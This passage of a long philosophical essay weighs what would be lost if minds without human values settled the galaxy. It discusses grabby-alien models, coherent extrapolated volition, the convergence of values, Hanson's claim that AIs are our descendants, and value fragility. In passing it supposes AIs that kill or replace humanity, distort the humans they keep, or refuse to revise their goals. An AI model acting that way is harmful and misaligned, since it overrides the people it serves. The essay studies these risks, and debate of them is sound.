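Wiley treats step 1 as an axiom. He claims that any purpose the universe has would require conscious minds, but he doesn't say what that purpose is, or even that there is one. This gives us no reason to preserve consciousness regardless of what it is like, since a galaxy of tortured minds would also meet the condition in step 1. Wiley's better argument is that future thinkers may work out what the purpose is, so we should make sure there are some. That argument favours minds that ask questions over the contented minds, which could keep consciousness going for billions of years without wondering what it was for.

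The evidence for step 2 comes from a single species, which has not yet made an upload. Wiley assumes that humans are typical of species that reach our level of intelligence, and admits that this is difficult to prove. In step 4, he has to rule out other explanations for the absence of alien visitors, such as a preference for staying at home. He replies that any such explanation would have to hold for practically every intelligent species. This is a good answer to theories about what aliens want, but it is weak against the suggestion that travel between stars is much harder than it looks, because a physical obstacle would stop every species. It would also stop humans, so step 7 would fail.

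Step 6 depends on very long timescales. Wiley accepts that gamma-ray bursts and nearby supernovae are unlikely to destroy us soon, but he wants consciousness to last for as long as physics allows. He worries more about wars and destructive ideologies, which could spread between planets in regular contact. He also concedes that AI might itself destroy humanity, but answers that no ban would hold and that any civilisation confined to one place will eventually perish. That eventual danger is no reason to hurry, because if natural disasters gave humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per century, spending ten centuries on designing the travellers well would add a risk of only about 1 in 1,000. The case for launching soon must therefore rest on Wiley's other claim, that dangers of our own making are unusually high now.

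Wiley also assumes that digital minds would be conscious. If they were not, following his advice would fill the galaxy with unfeeling machines, which would have no purpose according to step 1.

Even if every step is sound, the argument supports only preserving consciousness, and kind strangers are as conscious as uploads. To conclude that the travellers should have human values, Wiley would have to add that human values make conscious life better, or that humanity's own role matters separately. He leans towards the second claim. He ranks uploads above AI because existing people would live on as uploads, whereas AIs would be a new generation of minds to whom people would have to pass on their values and desires. Uploads would also keep the uniquely human way of being intelligent and sentient, which an AI built on Earth would share only in part. Brains enhanced with implants would have both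 advantages, but they would be harder to send to the stars.

Both reasons concern what humanity keeps, and neither shows that the universe would have less purpose with AI aboard. Wiley confirms this when he grants that, if intelligence is common, other species could keep up the universe's purpose without us. He says humanity might still want to play an active role in it, but that is a preference for one's own kind, which others in the universe have no reason to share.

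### If others would take our place

Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, asks what would follow if an astronomer found city lights on a planet of Proxima Centauri. Neighbours that close would suggest that the galaxy has billions of civilisations, and if humanity destroyed itself, one of them would take our place. Tabarrok therefore argues that if alien lives matter morally, humanity's importance is only the difference between what we would achieve and what our replacement would. Parfit's claim that a war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99 per cent of humanity would then be much weaker.

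Suppose that without humans, others would settle a fraction *q* of the region humans could have settled, and would achieve there a fraction *r* of the value humans would have achieved there. They would replace *qr* of the total value humans would have achieved, so 1 − *qr* of it would be lost. If *q* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.5, others would replace 40 per cent of the value and 60 per cent would be lost.

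Rarity affects this calculation only through *q*. If the universe held a billion civilisations, all too far away ever to reach our region, humanity's share of all value would be tiny, but *q* would be zero and the full 100 per cent would still be lost without us. Conversely, humans could be alone today and still be partly replaceable, if another intelligent species would evolve on Earth after they were gone.

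### How far away others might be

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors present a model that helps to estimate *q*. It describes civilisations they call "grabby", which spread in every direction at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent civilisations like ours from arising there. Its three parameters are how often grabby civilisations arise, how steeply the chance of one arising grows with time, and how fast they spread.

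Hanson and colleagues model how the chance of advanced life grows with time by assuming that evolution had to get through several very improbable "hard steps" to produce it. If there are *n* steps, the chance of completing them within a time *T* is proportional to *Tⁿ*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2⁶, or 64, times the chance. Based on the timing of life on Earth, they take six as their middle estimate and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

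If this is right, humans are surprisingly early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly two thousand times as long. Unless their planets are nearly all uninhabitable, most advanced life should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so anyone who finds themselves in empty space must have appeared before that happened.

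To estimate how often grabby civilisations arise, they treat the present as a typical date for one to begin, since humans might found one within the next ten million years. Because we see no grabby civilisations in the sky, they conclude that such civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light. Slow settlers would appear to us as patches in the sky, usually much larger than the full Moon. Fast settlers arrive soon after their light does, so few observers have time to see them coming.

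On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. There is about one grabby civilisation for every million galaxies. A million galaxies fill a cube about 800 million light years wide at the density used in the model, which counts many small galaxies.

The Milky Way would probably have no other civilisations. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect even one other to have ever existed here only if more than 10,000 quiet civilisations arise for each one that becomes grabby. Wiley could therefore be right about our galaxy even if the universe is crowded. But *q* could still be high in the long run, because distant settlers would eventually reach much of what humans had left empty.

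*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the model's foundations, drawing on the history of how life and Earth's surface changed together. It proposes that beings like humans were more likely to evolve than the model implies, but does not claim to have refuted it. Without hard steps, the date when humans appeared looks much less surprising, and there is less need for a deadline to explain it.

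In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the astronomer David Kipping (2026) assumes, without relying on hard steps, that every galaxy has the same constant chance of launching self-copying probes, or something else that spreads and leaves no room for observers like us. Suppose that such launches became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and that the probes travel at a tenth of light speed. They would fill half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. For probes close to light speed, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. So either such launches are extraordinarily rare, or we live in a region the probes haven't reached.

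Kipping shows that the choice between these depends on anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we exist to observe anything. One rule is to reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Since observers like us could only live in the gaps, finding ourselves in one is almost no evidence of how full the universe is. Another rule is to give more weight to universes that contain more observers. If launches increase in proportion to the number of civilisations, a higher launch rate means more observers but leaves them less room. Their number is proportional to *λe*^(−*kλ*), where *λ* is the launch rate and *k* is a constant, and it is greatest when the universe is about 63 per cent full. Philosophers have not agreed on which rule is correct, so any estimate of *q* depends on a disputed choice.

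We also might not notice settlers. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expansion is highly visible, though it notes that a survey for waste heat found no galaxy obviously dominated by a large civilisation. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the changes are subtle, we can no longer infer from the empty sky how fast settlers move. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) notes that a mostly settled universe with an empty region around us is in tension with the principle that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. Searches of distant galaxies could in principle resolve the question.

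### Whether others would do as well

Maxime Riché examined both parts of the calculation in a series of posts in 2025. The first, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, states two hypotheses. One is that other civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humans settle space, which would make *q* high. The other is that they would produce about as much value from those resources as humans would, which would make *r* near 1.

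Riché's best estimate for *q* is at least 0.84. It depends on evidential decision theory, under which people should treat their own choices as evidence about what others like them will choose. A large enough universe might contain exact copies of us, and more of them if civilisations were common. Someone who thinks of herself as choosing for all her copies therefore gives extra weight to crowded universes, where others are close enough to take our place. Riché accepts that the first hypothesis may be largely wrong under causal decision theory, where only the effects of a choice matter. People who reject evidential decision theory therefore have no reason to adopt the figure of 0.84.

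The case for a high *r* appears in the sixth post, *The Convergent Path to the Stars*. It starts from the principle that if we know of nothing that distinguishes humans from other settlers, we should expect similar value from both. Riché then describes a series of contests that narrow down who settles space. The kind of life that develops fastest beats slower kinds, one intelligent species comes to dominate its planet, and the most productive societies overtake the others. The winners on different planets might therefore resemble one another. The post does not review the arguments against this view.

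One argument against it is that the contests select for success at expanding. A species could need cooperation and science to reach the stars without caring about anyone outside its own group. A critic also told Riché that similarity seemed implausible because people have at least some control over what humans do in the future. Riché replied that the hypothesis concerns how much value we should expect from each kind of civilisation, not how much difference our efforts make. Riché thinks we are too uncertain about the far future to say that human ancestry makes it better. But being unable to predict either future in detail does not mean we should expect them to be equally good, because we know that humans can love and be kind and don't know whether aliens can.

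The comments on Tabarrok's essay show how much the answer depends on metaethics. David Mathers wrote that humans are more likely than aliens to produce high value because our idea of high value is human. A commenter called Arepo replied that if people can be right or wrong about value, as they can about mathematics, aliens are as likely to discover the truth as we are. Mathers's point is strongest if value is mind-dependent and we judge by our own standards. Moral realism alone is not enough to support Arepo's reply, because aliens might discover what is good and not care about it.

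Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who later objected to Musk's post, asked in the same discussion why anyone should worry about one university if others will go on teaching. He suspected that our attachment to our own legacy might be an evolved self-deception. But he also thought that our descendants might have kinds of experience that no other species would. If variety matters, aliens could live as well as humans and still not fully replace them, so *r* would be below 1.

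### How much our absence would cost

The table shows how much value would be lost without humanity, as a percentage of the value humans would have achieved. A negative *r* means the others would do more harm than good, and an *r* above 1 means they would do better than us.

| | *r* = −0.5 | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.2 | 110 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
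| *q* = 0.5 | 125 | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| *q* = 0.8 | 140 | 100 | 60 | 20 | −20 |

How much space others would take doesn't matter if they would achieve nothing of value, and how good they are hardly matters if they would take very little. At *q* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5, raising *r* by 0.1 lowers the loss by 8 percentage points, while raising *q* by 0.1 lowers it by 5. With Riché's figure of 0.84 for *q* and an *r* of 1, the loss falls to 16 per cent, which fits Riché's statement that the two hypotheses reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most.

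Nobody knows *q*, and it is zero if no one else would ever settle the region. Someone who thinks this is 50 per cent likely, and otherwise expects *q* to be 0.8 and *r* to be 0.5, should average losses of 100 and 60 per cent to get an expected loss of 80 per cent. Delay increases the loss further, because if others arrive a billion years later than humans would have, the region goes unused in the meantime.

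The same reasoning applies to launching a bad ship. Suppose a ship's descendants fill the whole region, keep everyone else out, and achieve a fraction *v* of what humans at their best would have achieved. Compared with sending nothing, the launch adds *v* − *qr*. If *q* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.5, a ship of uploads whose *v* is 1 adds 0.6. If the contented minds have a *v* of 0.2, sending them makes things worse by 0.2, because they displace others who would have done better. In an otherwise empty universe, sending them would add 0.2.

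Riché likewise regards releasing an AI with bad values as strongly negative. Alien civilisations have some chance of giving their own AIs good values, so we cannot treat an AI that already has bad values as equivalent to another civilisation. The gap between the uploads and the contented minds is 0.8 in both universes. The presence of other civilisations therefore makes it less important for humans to launch a ship, but if they do launch one, their choice of ship matters just as much.

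## What counts as human goodness, and what it takes to embody it

That calculation gave the uploads a *v* of 1 only because it assumed they were humans at their best. Actual humans often fall well short of that, so builders who want to send human values have to decide which ones to copy.

Suppose a crew far from home picks up a distress call from strangers who need half its fuel. If the crew's builders copied the values people act on, the crew might make excuses, because most people do far more for friends than for strangers. If they copied the values people profess, the crew would hand over the fuel, since nearly everyone says you should treat others as you want them to treat you. If they copied the values people would hold after reflection, nobody can be sure what the crew would do, because nobody has finished reflecting. Builders who wanted to send only human goodness would keep the impulse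 to help and leave out the excuses, but they would need a way to tell which parts of human nature are worth keeping.

### What people want and what others tell them to want

The AI researcher John Wentworth argues in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025) that what people value often differs from what they call good. He thinks people can discover their values by imagining things and noticing which ones fill them with yearning. His examples include a great night of dancing, fighting with friends, and a mathematical account of how minds work. He uses "goodness" to mean the messages people spread about what others should value. Parents, teachers and films taught him not to steal, to share, to follow authority and not to pick his nose. Some of these rules help people trust one another, but he suspects that others are taught because they help adults manage children.

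A crew with professed values would therefore get the rule against nose-picking along with the rule about helping strangers. It might get cruel rules too. Wentworth points out that in many times and places people have taught that men should not be attracted to men, which seldom changes the attraction but leaves many men ashamed or lonely. Even so, he advises against throwing out everything people teach, and imagines a man called Albert who does so and ends up distrusted, broke or in prison.

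Human goodness, in the sense of what is worth keeping, draws on both of Wentworth's categories, what people yearn for and what they preach. Wentworth himself says that love makes up a large part of both.

Some readers thought yearning was the wrong test. One sincerely valued helping sick friends but found the thought of bringing them groceries mostly annoying. Another described a twelve-year-old girl who loves a style of dress she picked up from older teenagers and rolls her eyes when her parents call kindness a virtue. Wentworth replied that the style is one of her values if it appeals to her in itself, but not if she is only anxious to be liked.

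These cases help explain what it takes to embody a value. People can learn a value from others and still embody it, and they don't have to enjoy acting on it. The reader with the groceries embodies kindness if they make the trip because their friend is ill. Someone who goes only to avoid looking selfish does not embody it, and would stay home if nobody could find out.

Another reader asked Wentworth about a sadist who loves torturing animals and has merely learned that others think it wrong. Wentworth answered that the sadist would have practical reasons to hold back, such as keeping his friends. But he accepted that if basically all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it. His position is consistent, but it means that we can't send only the good part of humanity by faithfully copying what people yearn for.

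### Coherent extrapolated volition

Idealised values are meant to deal with such cases. They are what people would value if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish to be. The best-known account is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes a goal for a very powerful AI. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, thought it hopeless to give such an AI a short list of moral principles. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and an AI that served only ten of them might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their liberty.

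Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew the facts. To extrapolate someone's volition is to work out what they would want under improved conditions. Knowing more is one such condition, and Yudkowsky lists several others.

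Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they thought faster, which also covers thinking better, and if they were more the people they wished to be. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and claims that Steve must be stopped from hurting people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If Fred would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky uses "human" for what we are and "humane" for what we, being human, wish we were. He also asks what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", because people who reflected alone would miss what they could learn from each other.

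The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition and act where the results agree. Yudkowsky names three things that can weaken a result:

- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred might or might not want a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would want the banana only if he didn't have it.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so agreement is not a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. For example, if our distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand, the AI should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill our lives with them. If human wishes turned out to be too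 chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely rather than guess.

Yudkowsky thought this process would bring out the best in human nature, but he wrote that he was not sure. His doubt is reasonable, because idealised values are not good by definition. Idealising the sadist's values removes his cruelty if he wishes he were kinder, but if he is proud of being cruel, reflection may leave him cruel and better informed. Other people's wishes would probably outweigh his, but only because most people are not like him.

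Working out idealised values also wouldn't produce a crew that embodies them. An AI could calculate what humanity would want on reflection without caring about those values. Uploads would start with the values of the people they were copied from, including the ones those people wished they didn't have, and would have to do the reflecting themselves.

### Whether people would agree after reflecting

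In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why different people's idealised values should agree. Yudkowsky believes that a future shaped by slightly wrong values would be worth little, and gives the example of people replaying one perfect experience for ever. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with that future. They might change their minds on reflection, but he calls the idea that people's values would generally converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

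Carlsmith supports this with an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share the same track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so on that stretch it doesn't matter which train you take. Further on, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, nearly all moral outlooks agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, but they disagree in extreme cases. Carlsmith's example is two sorts of utilitarian who think in the same style and write for the same blogs. One wants as much bliss as possible, while the other cares only about reducing suffering and would be satisfied by a universe with nobody in it.

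Mistaken beliefs about the world tend to lead to failed predictions, so people can correct them. Yudkowsky has argued that nothing similar corrects values, so an AI thinking over its goals could settle on almost anything. Carlsmith replies that humans also have messy, conflicting motives, and that the values each person reaches on reflection may depend on the motives they started with. People share genes, brains and much of their upbringing, but nobody has shown that this is enough to lead them to the same values. Selfishness is an even simpler obstacle to agreement, since Bob can want the best for himself, and Sally the best for herself, however long they reflect.

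Yudkowsky planned for some disagreement by having his AI leave questions open where people's wishes diverge. But people might agree mainly on prohibitions. Nearly everyone might agree that a crew should not torture anyone, while disagreeing about what it should do with a hundred empty star systems.

Carlsmith thinks many people would create a far better future than a machine that cared only about making paperclips, and he does not conclude that humans would be terrible for one another. He also notes that the problem looks so severe because we are imagining one mind that controls everything. People have never all had the same goals, and they live together partly because no one has that much power. Builders who take this seriously might send a crew whose members disagree but know how to share power.

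### Concern for all minds as a human value

Cosmopolitan values, which give weight to the good of all minds, however strange, may seem to escape this dispute, because they don't favour humans. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, argues that they are human values all the same. People have narrow desires, such as wanting vanilla ice cream, and broad ones, such as wanting everyone to have ice cream they enjoy. Soares doesn't mind if the minds of the future dislike vanilla. He fears that they may also lack the broad desires. His argument can be set out in four steps:

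1. Many humans care about the good of all minds.
2. They do so because of the kind of minds they have, and a mind can be intelligent or sentient without this concern.
3. So other minds may not care about anyone else's good.
4. So people who want a future that is good for all kinds of minds must make sure that those who shape it care about this.

The second step is the controversial one, and Soares illustrates it with a parable. Travellers from Earth meet the Ant Queen's Horde and say how happy they are to have company in the universe. The queen's drones answer that they would like to kill the travellers and take their resources, but propose to trade because the travellers are too powerful. The humans learn that the queen is sentient and ask whether all sentient life naturally respects other sentient life. The drones reply that this is "a you thing".

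The parable and the contented minds both show that nothing in the idea of a sentient mind guarantees concern for others. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the result to the paradox of tolerance. People who want a universe full of diverse civilisations cannot give control of it to a mind that would prevent any others from arising. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would welcome a few minds with no interest in variety or sentience, in the distant future and with safeguards.

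Cosmopolitan values can be human values even if most humans don't live by them. As Carlsmith points out, people care a lot about themselves, their families and their own communities. Some people act on a concern for all minds, many profess it, and an unknown number would keep it after reflection. This concern is also the part of human values that the kind strangers have in common with humans.

### How likely kindness is in other minds

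The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that cosmopolitan values are not guaranteed, but he thinks Soares is too confident that other minds would have no kindness. By kindness he means a willingness to use at least a little of one's resources to help weaker beings get what they want. He estimates that humanity as a whole would give much more than a millionth of its resources to this. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and they have at least some kindness, so he finds it odd to be very sure that other minds would give less than a trillionth of theirs.

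An opponent can say that this argument rests on a question chosen after the fact to suit humans, because any species might assume that its own peculiarities are common. Christiano accepts that this objection would be fair if humans had predicted that AIs would like art because humans like it. But any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will spare it, so humans did not choose the question to suit themselves.

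Yudkowsky has attributed human kindness to a series of accidents, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand others. Christiano thinks this makes kindness elsewhere more likely, because if ten separate factors can each make a species a little kinder, other species will probably have some of them. AIs have influences of their own, since they learn by imitating people and their trainers reward them for being nice. Christiano could accept a probability of kindness of 50 per cent or somewhat less, but not one close to zero.

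Soares answers that there are many ways to care slightly about humans, and most would not be good for them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to the book, gives examples. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or keep people alive while altering them to suit its tastes. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Christiano replies that people who want to help others will normally try something else if their help is hated, and can leave the others alone if they find no good way to help. Soares partly concedes this, allowing that an AI might keep humans alive but distort them.

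Christiano has the stronger position on certainty, because a single example cannot support extreme confidence in either direction. But the small amounts of concern for weaker beings that he defends matter more to people in an AI's path than to someone choosing which minds to send to other stars. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, a mind that gave a billionth of its resources to weaker beings would leave them 100 stars. This could save a civilisation, but what happened around the other stars would depend on what else the mind cared about.

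### What a capable mind would have anyway

People hope for more than kindness in their successors. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Alexander compares two stories. In one, robots with recognisable hopes and dreams settle the galaxy, make art we might not understand, and remember humans fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, lived as distinct individuals, and had art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He also doesn't want them to take humanity's place by force, because an intelligent species that kills to get what it wants is less superior than it thinks.

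Some of these traits are useful for almost any goal. Alexander notes that even the paperclip machine would study physics. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares, explains why a mind could investigate the world without feeling curious. A person who hears squawking in the bathroom goes to look because she wants to know what it is. Another kind of mind could decide whether to look by estimating how useful the information would be (its "value of information" in decision theory). It could also learn from experience that odd noises are often worth checking, even when the benefit isn't obvious.

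A similar calculation can replace boredom. The supplement describes a mind that wants only to eat the tastiest cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying different recipes, then use every other galaxy to make the best one over and over. It would know that humans would find this tedious, but it wouldn't care. Telling it how pleasant curiosity feels wouldn't persuade it, because a mind that doesn't already pursue pleasant feelings has no reason to want them.

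This comparison separates what a capable mind would need from what someone would have to put there:

| Trait | What most capable minds would need | What builders would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Perhaps nothing; nobody knows | Whatever gives rise to experience |
| Individuality | Separate decisions where messages are slow | Members with characters and aims of their own |
| Science | Physics and engineering | A wish to understand for its own sake |
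| Curiosity | A habit of checking surprises | Delight in finding out |
| Art and music | Perhaps nothing | A love of making and enjoying them |
| Philosophy | Thought about how to decide well | Interest in questions with no practical use |
| Restraint | Peace with anyone strong enough to fight back | Respect for those who are not |

The requirements for consciousness are the hardest to specify. Alexander hopes it is a basic feature of information processing, in which case any mind able to replace us would have it. But he allows that only a few kinds of processing may produce it, and that AIs may lack whatever human brains have. He suspects music is a by-product of how human brains happen to work.

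Yudkowsky and Soares show that a capable mind could do without these feelings, but not that future AIs will. Although curiosity probably evolved in humans because it was useful, we have come to love discovery for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares grant in their supplement that something similar might happen in AIs trained on human language, but they expect the AIs' version to differ from ours.

Alexander's list also leaves out how the members of a crew treat one another. A crew could be conscious, artistic and endlessly curious, and leave humanity in peace, which is most of what he asks for, but it would have very little human goodness if its members treated one another with contempt.

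### Four kinds of descent

People who care about our successors often care about their descent as well as their character. A mind can descend from us in at least four ways. A child born from a frozen embryo at another star would descend from us biologically. An upload would descend from us as a copy of a human mind. An AI trained on human writing descends from us culturally, as a pupil does from her teacher. A being can also descend from us in its values, if it holds them because we passed them on.

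Someone can have one of these kinds of descent without another. The child from the embryo might know no human culture if the machine that raised her taught her none, and a son can inherit his father's looks, language and religion but reject everything his father valued. Sharing a value with us also doesn't make someone our descendant, since aliens who had never heard of us might be kind.

Some people hope that humans and AIs will merge, combining their lines of descent. Alexander thinks this will not happen by default. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, teams of humans and chess programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. If that pattern holds beyond chess, a merged crew would do worse than a crew of AIs alone, although builders might still want the human part for its own sake.

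Robin Hanson, the economist behind the model of grabby civilisations, argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (2026) that AIs are literally our descendants. He uses a general version of Darwin's theory, in which selection can act wherever things tend to cause similar things with the same tendency, and the later things are descendants of the earlier ones. This covers evolution through DNA and also through culture, which he thinks has driven most human change for hundreds of thousands of years. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals and indulgent towards descendants, even strange ones. Hanson concludes that future AIs, which do not yet exist alongside us as rivals, count as descendants.

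Hanson defines descendants so broadly that if you kick some pebbles and they knock others in the same direction, the others are technically your descendants. So are a computer virus you write and any novels inspired by one you wrote. Hanson accepts this, but says that some descendants deserve more indulgence than others. The most deserving inherit more of our features, need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AIs will do well on these criteria because they are inheriting nearly everything they can from our culture.

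By accepting the pebbles, Hanson concedes that descent alone is not enough. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the further tests, and none of them requires kindness. "Features" could include kindness, but they could equally include engineering skill or a taste for conquest. The test of avoiding harm to other descendants comes closest to requiring kindness, but the contented minds would meet it by staying out of everyone's way.

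*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on the blog On Memetics, objects that Hanson mixes up separate lines of inheritance. An AI may inherit human ideas, but it will not inherit human DNA unless someone preserves it. A person who objects to AIs replacing humans may therefore be defending one line against another, which does not mean they misunderstand evolution. A reader of Hanson's 2026 post similarly argued that even if AIs also count as "descendants", people who care about having biological descendants need a reason to extend that care to AIs.

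Selection favours people who indulge their descendants, but it doesn't follow that people should indulge them. Sidgwick's warning against confusing what is with what ought to be applies here. Suppose that engineers in Ohio had built the Ant Queen and taught her English and algebra. She would be humanity's descendant by culture, but she would still want to kill the travellers for their resources. Someone might feel more responsible for her, or even fonder of her, but her origin would not make her desire to kill any better.

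Hanson's better argument is that AIs will inherit our values too. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he wrote that people are giving AIs tendencies towards awe, laughter, love and friendship because they want AIs to share our world. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith objects that an AI trained to fit into the human economy might still not have human values. The argument is even weaker for the ships, because a crew that will never live or work among humans does not need to fit in with them. Its builders would need some other reason to give it these tendencies.

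Hanson also holds that human values have changed greatly over the centuries, mostly for reasons other than careful reflection, and that they will keep changing even without AI. If he is right, biological descent does not guarantee shared values either. He adds that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not stop us from becoming different from them. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone would be glad to have been created with their own values, including beings who wanted to maximise suffering. He suggests asking whether the Greeks would, on reflection, approve of our values. If Aristotle would come to see that slavery is wrong, abolishing it was progress by his own idealised standards. This gives us a reason to welcome some descendants who differ from us, but the reason is their values, not their descent.

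### Sorting the ships

The four ships show how little a crew's goodness can depend on its descent from humans. None of the crews descends from humans biologically. Suppose the builders train the unfeeling machines on every book, film and song in human history, but give the kind strangers concern for others and almost no human culture. The contented minds receive only what they need to run their ship.

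| Ship | Copied mind | Human culture | Values shared with humans | Human goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | Yes | Nearly all | Nearly all | Kindness, fairness and love, mixed with human faults |
| Unfeeling machines | No | A great deal, as information | None that they feel | None |
| Kind strangers | No | Very little | Concern for others | Kindness, without human forms of love |
| Contented minds | No | Technical knowledge only | Liking for pleasure | None |

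If we rank the four crews by how much of human minds and culture they copy, the uploads come first, the machines second, and the other two well behind. If we rank them by human goodness, the uploads and the kind strangers are both ahead of the machines and the contented minds. Whether the uploads or the kind strangers come first depends on how much human love adds to goodness and how much human cruelty takes away. The contented minds rank behind them both because they have pleasure but no kindness, fairness or love.

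If the uploads could not travel, builders who cared most about cultural descent would send the machines, which could reproduce every human song. Those who cared most about goodness would instead send the kind strangers, who would answer the distress call even though the songs would sound like noise to them.

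## The argument that minds without human values would be a loss

The kind strangers have no human form of love, and the contented minds have no kindness. If each missing good made a future only slightly worse, builders could accept a gap in return for some other advantage. Yudkowsky has long argued that leaving out even one human value could cost nearly everything. With its unstated steps filled in, his argument runs like this:

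1. What humans find valuable has many parts, such as happiness, friendship, discovery and variety.
2. A part will last into the far future only if something there wants it.
3. Minds without human values would not want most of these parts.
4. So most of the parts would disappear.
5. A future without them is worth very little, even if it keeps the rest.
6. So a future that belongs to minds without human values would lose most of its value.

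"Value" here means value by the standards humans would hold after reflection. Someone who thinks each crew should judge its own future will reject the argument from the start.

### A mind without boredom

In his essay *Value is Fragile* (reproduced on Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that shares almost all human values but cannot get bored. It works out which experience is best and replays it until the end of time, across as much of space as it can reach. The experience could be a rich one, such as the evening two people realise they are in love. The mind would never feel that anything was wrong, because its makers left out boredom.

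Yudkowsky gives two more cases. One mind wants the feelings humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has no friends. Another makes genuine discoveries but places no value on experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether the second mind is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose loss would be enough to ruin the future, but he doesn't claim this of every value.

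People often reply that a clever mind would notice its mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares answer, in *Won’t it realize that its goals are boring?*, that the mind was never trying to have fun, so it isn't making a mistake about how to do so. It would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had. Others reply that boredom must be useful because it evolved, but the cheesecake lover in the previous section had no further use for novelty once it had found the best recipe.

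A simple rule against repetition would be a poor substitute for boredom. Yudkowsky has pointed out that nobody gets bored with breathing, while a video game level with slightly different colours is still the same level. A crew built only to avoid exact repetition might live through essentially the same evening for ever, changing only trivial details.

Yudkowsky fears a dull future, not a strange one. He would be happy with a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to share, and he thinks a successful future would look something like that. He says a full defence would take in about three-quarters of what he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias, and the essay mostly states the conclusion. His three cases are good evidence that some omissions would be terrible by most people's standards, but much weaker evidence that most would be.

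### Why something has to want it

Yudkowsky's version of the second premise is that a wonderful future needs something that wants it and acts to bring it about, just as a mind that wants paperclips has to make them. He and Soares are more cautious in *Losing the Future*, a 2025 online supplement to their book. They write that the main reason to expect some feature of minds in the distant future is that something actively wants it there.

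Yudkowsky and Soares apply this first to consciousness. The computer Deep Blue played chess well without enjoying it, and adding pleasure and pain would not have improved its play. They suspect that highly efficient minds could do without experience, and that an AI that started out conscious might even remove its own consciousness if it had no use for it. They remember enthusiasts who wrongly insisted that only a neuron-by-neuron copy of a human brain could be intelligent. If forced to give a number, they would put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at well under 50 per cent, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still. They call this a guess and say they wouldn't be shocked to be wrong.

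Taken literally, the premise is false. Nobody wanted snowflakes to be beautiful, and natural selection produced love without anyone wanting it to. Good things can also last because they are useful or come with something useful. The premise is more plausible for a future in which powerful minds use nearly all matter and energy. Wild flowers can grow beside a village for centuries without anyone caring about them, but once somebody can profit from every square metre, they survive only where somebody wants them.

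### When small differences matter

How thoroughly the minds remake their surroundings therefore matters, and Carlsmith includes it in his definition of value fragility. Value fragility is the claim that if two agents, A and B, would have slightly different values on reflection, we should expect, by default, that a future optimised very intensely for A's values will be "quite low in value" by B's. Optimising for something means searching the available options for the one that scores highest on it. If the difference in values has the same effect in both directions, an AI would find a future shaped by human values as empty as humans would find the AI's.

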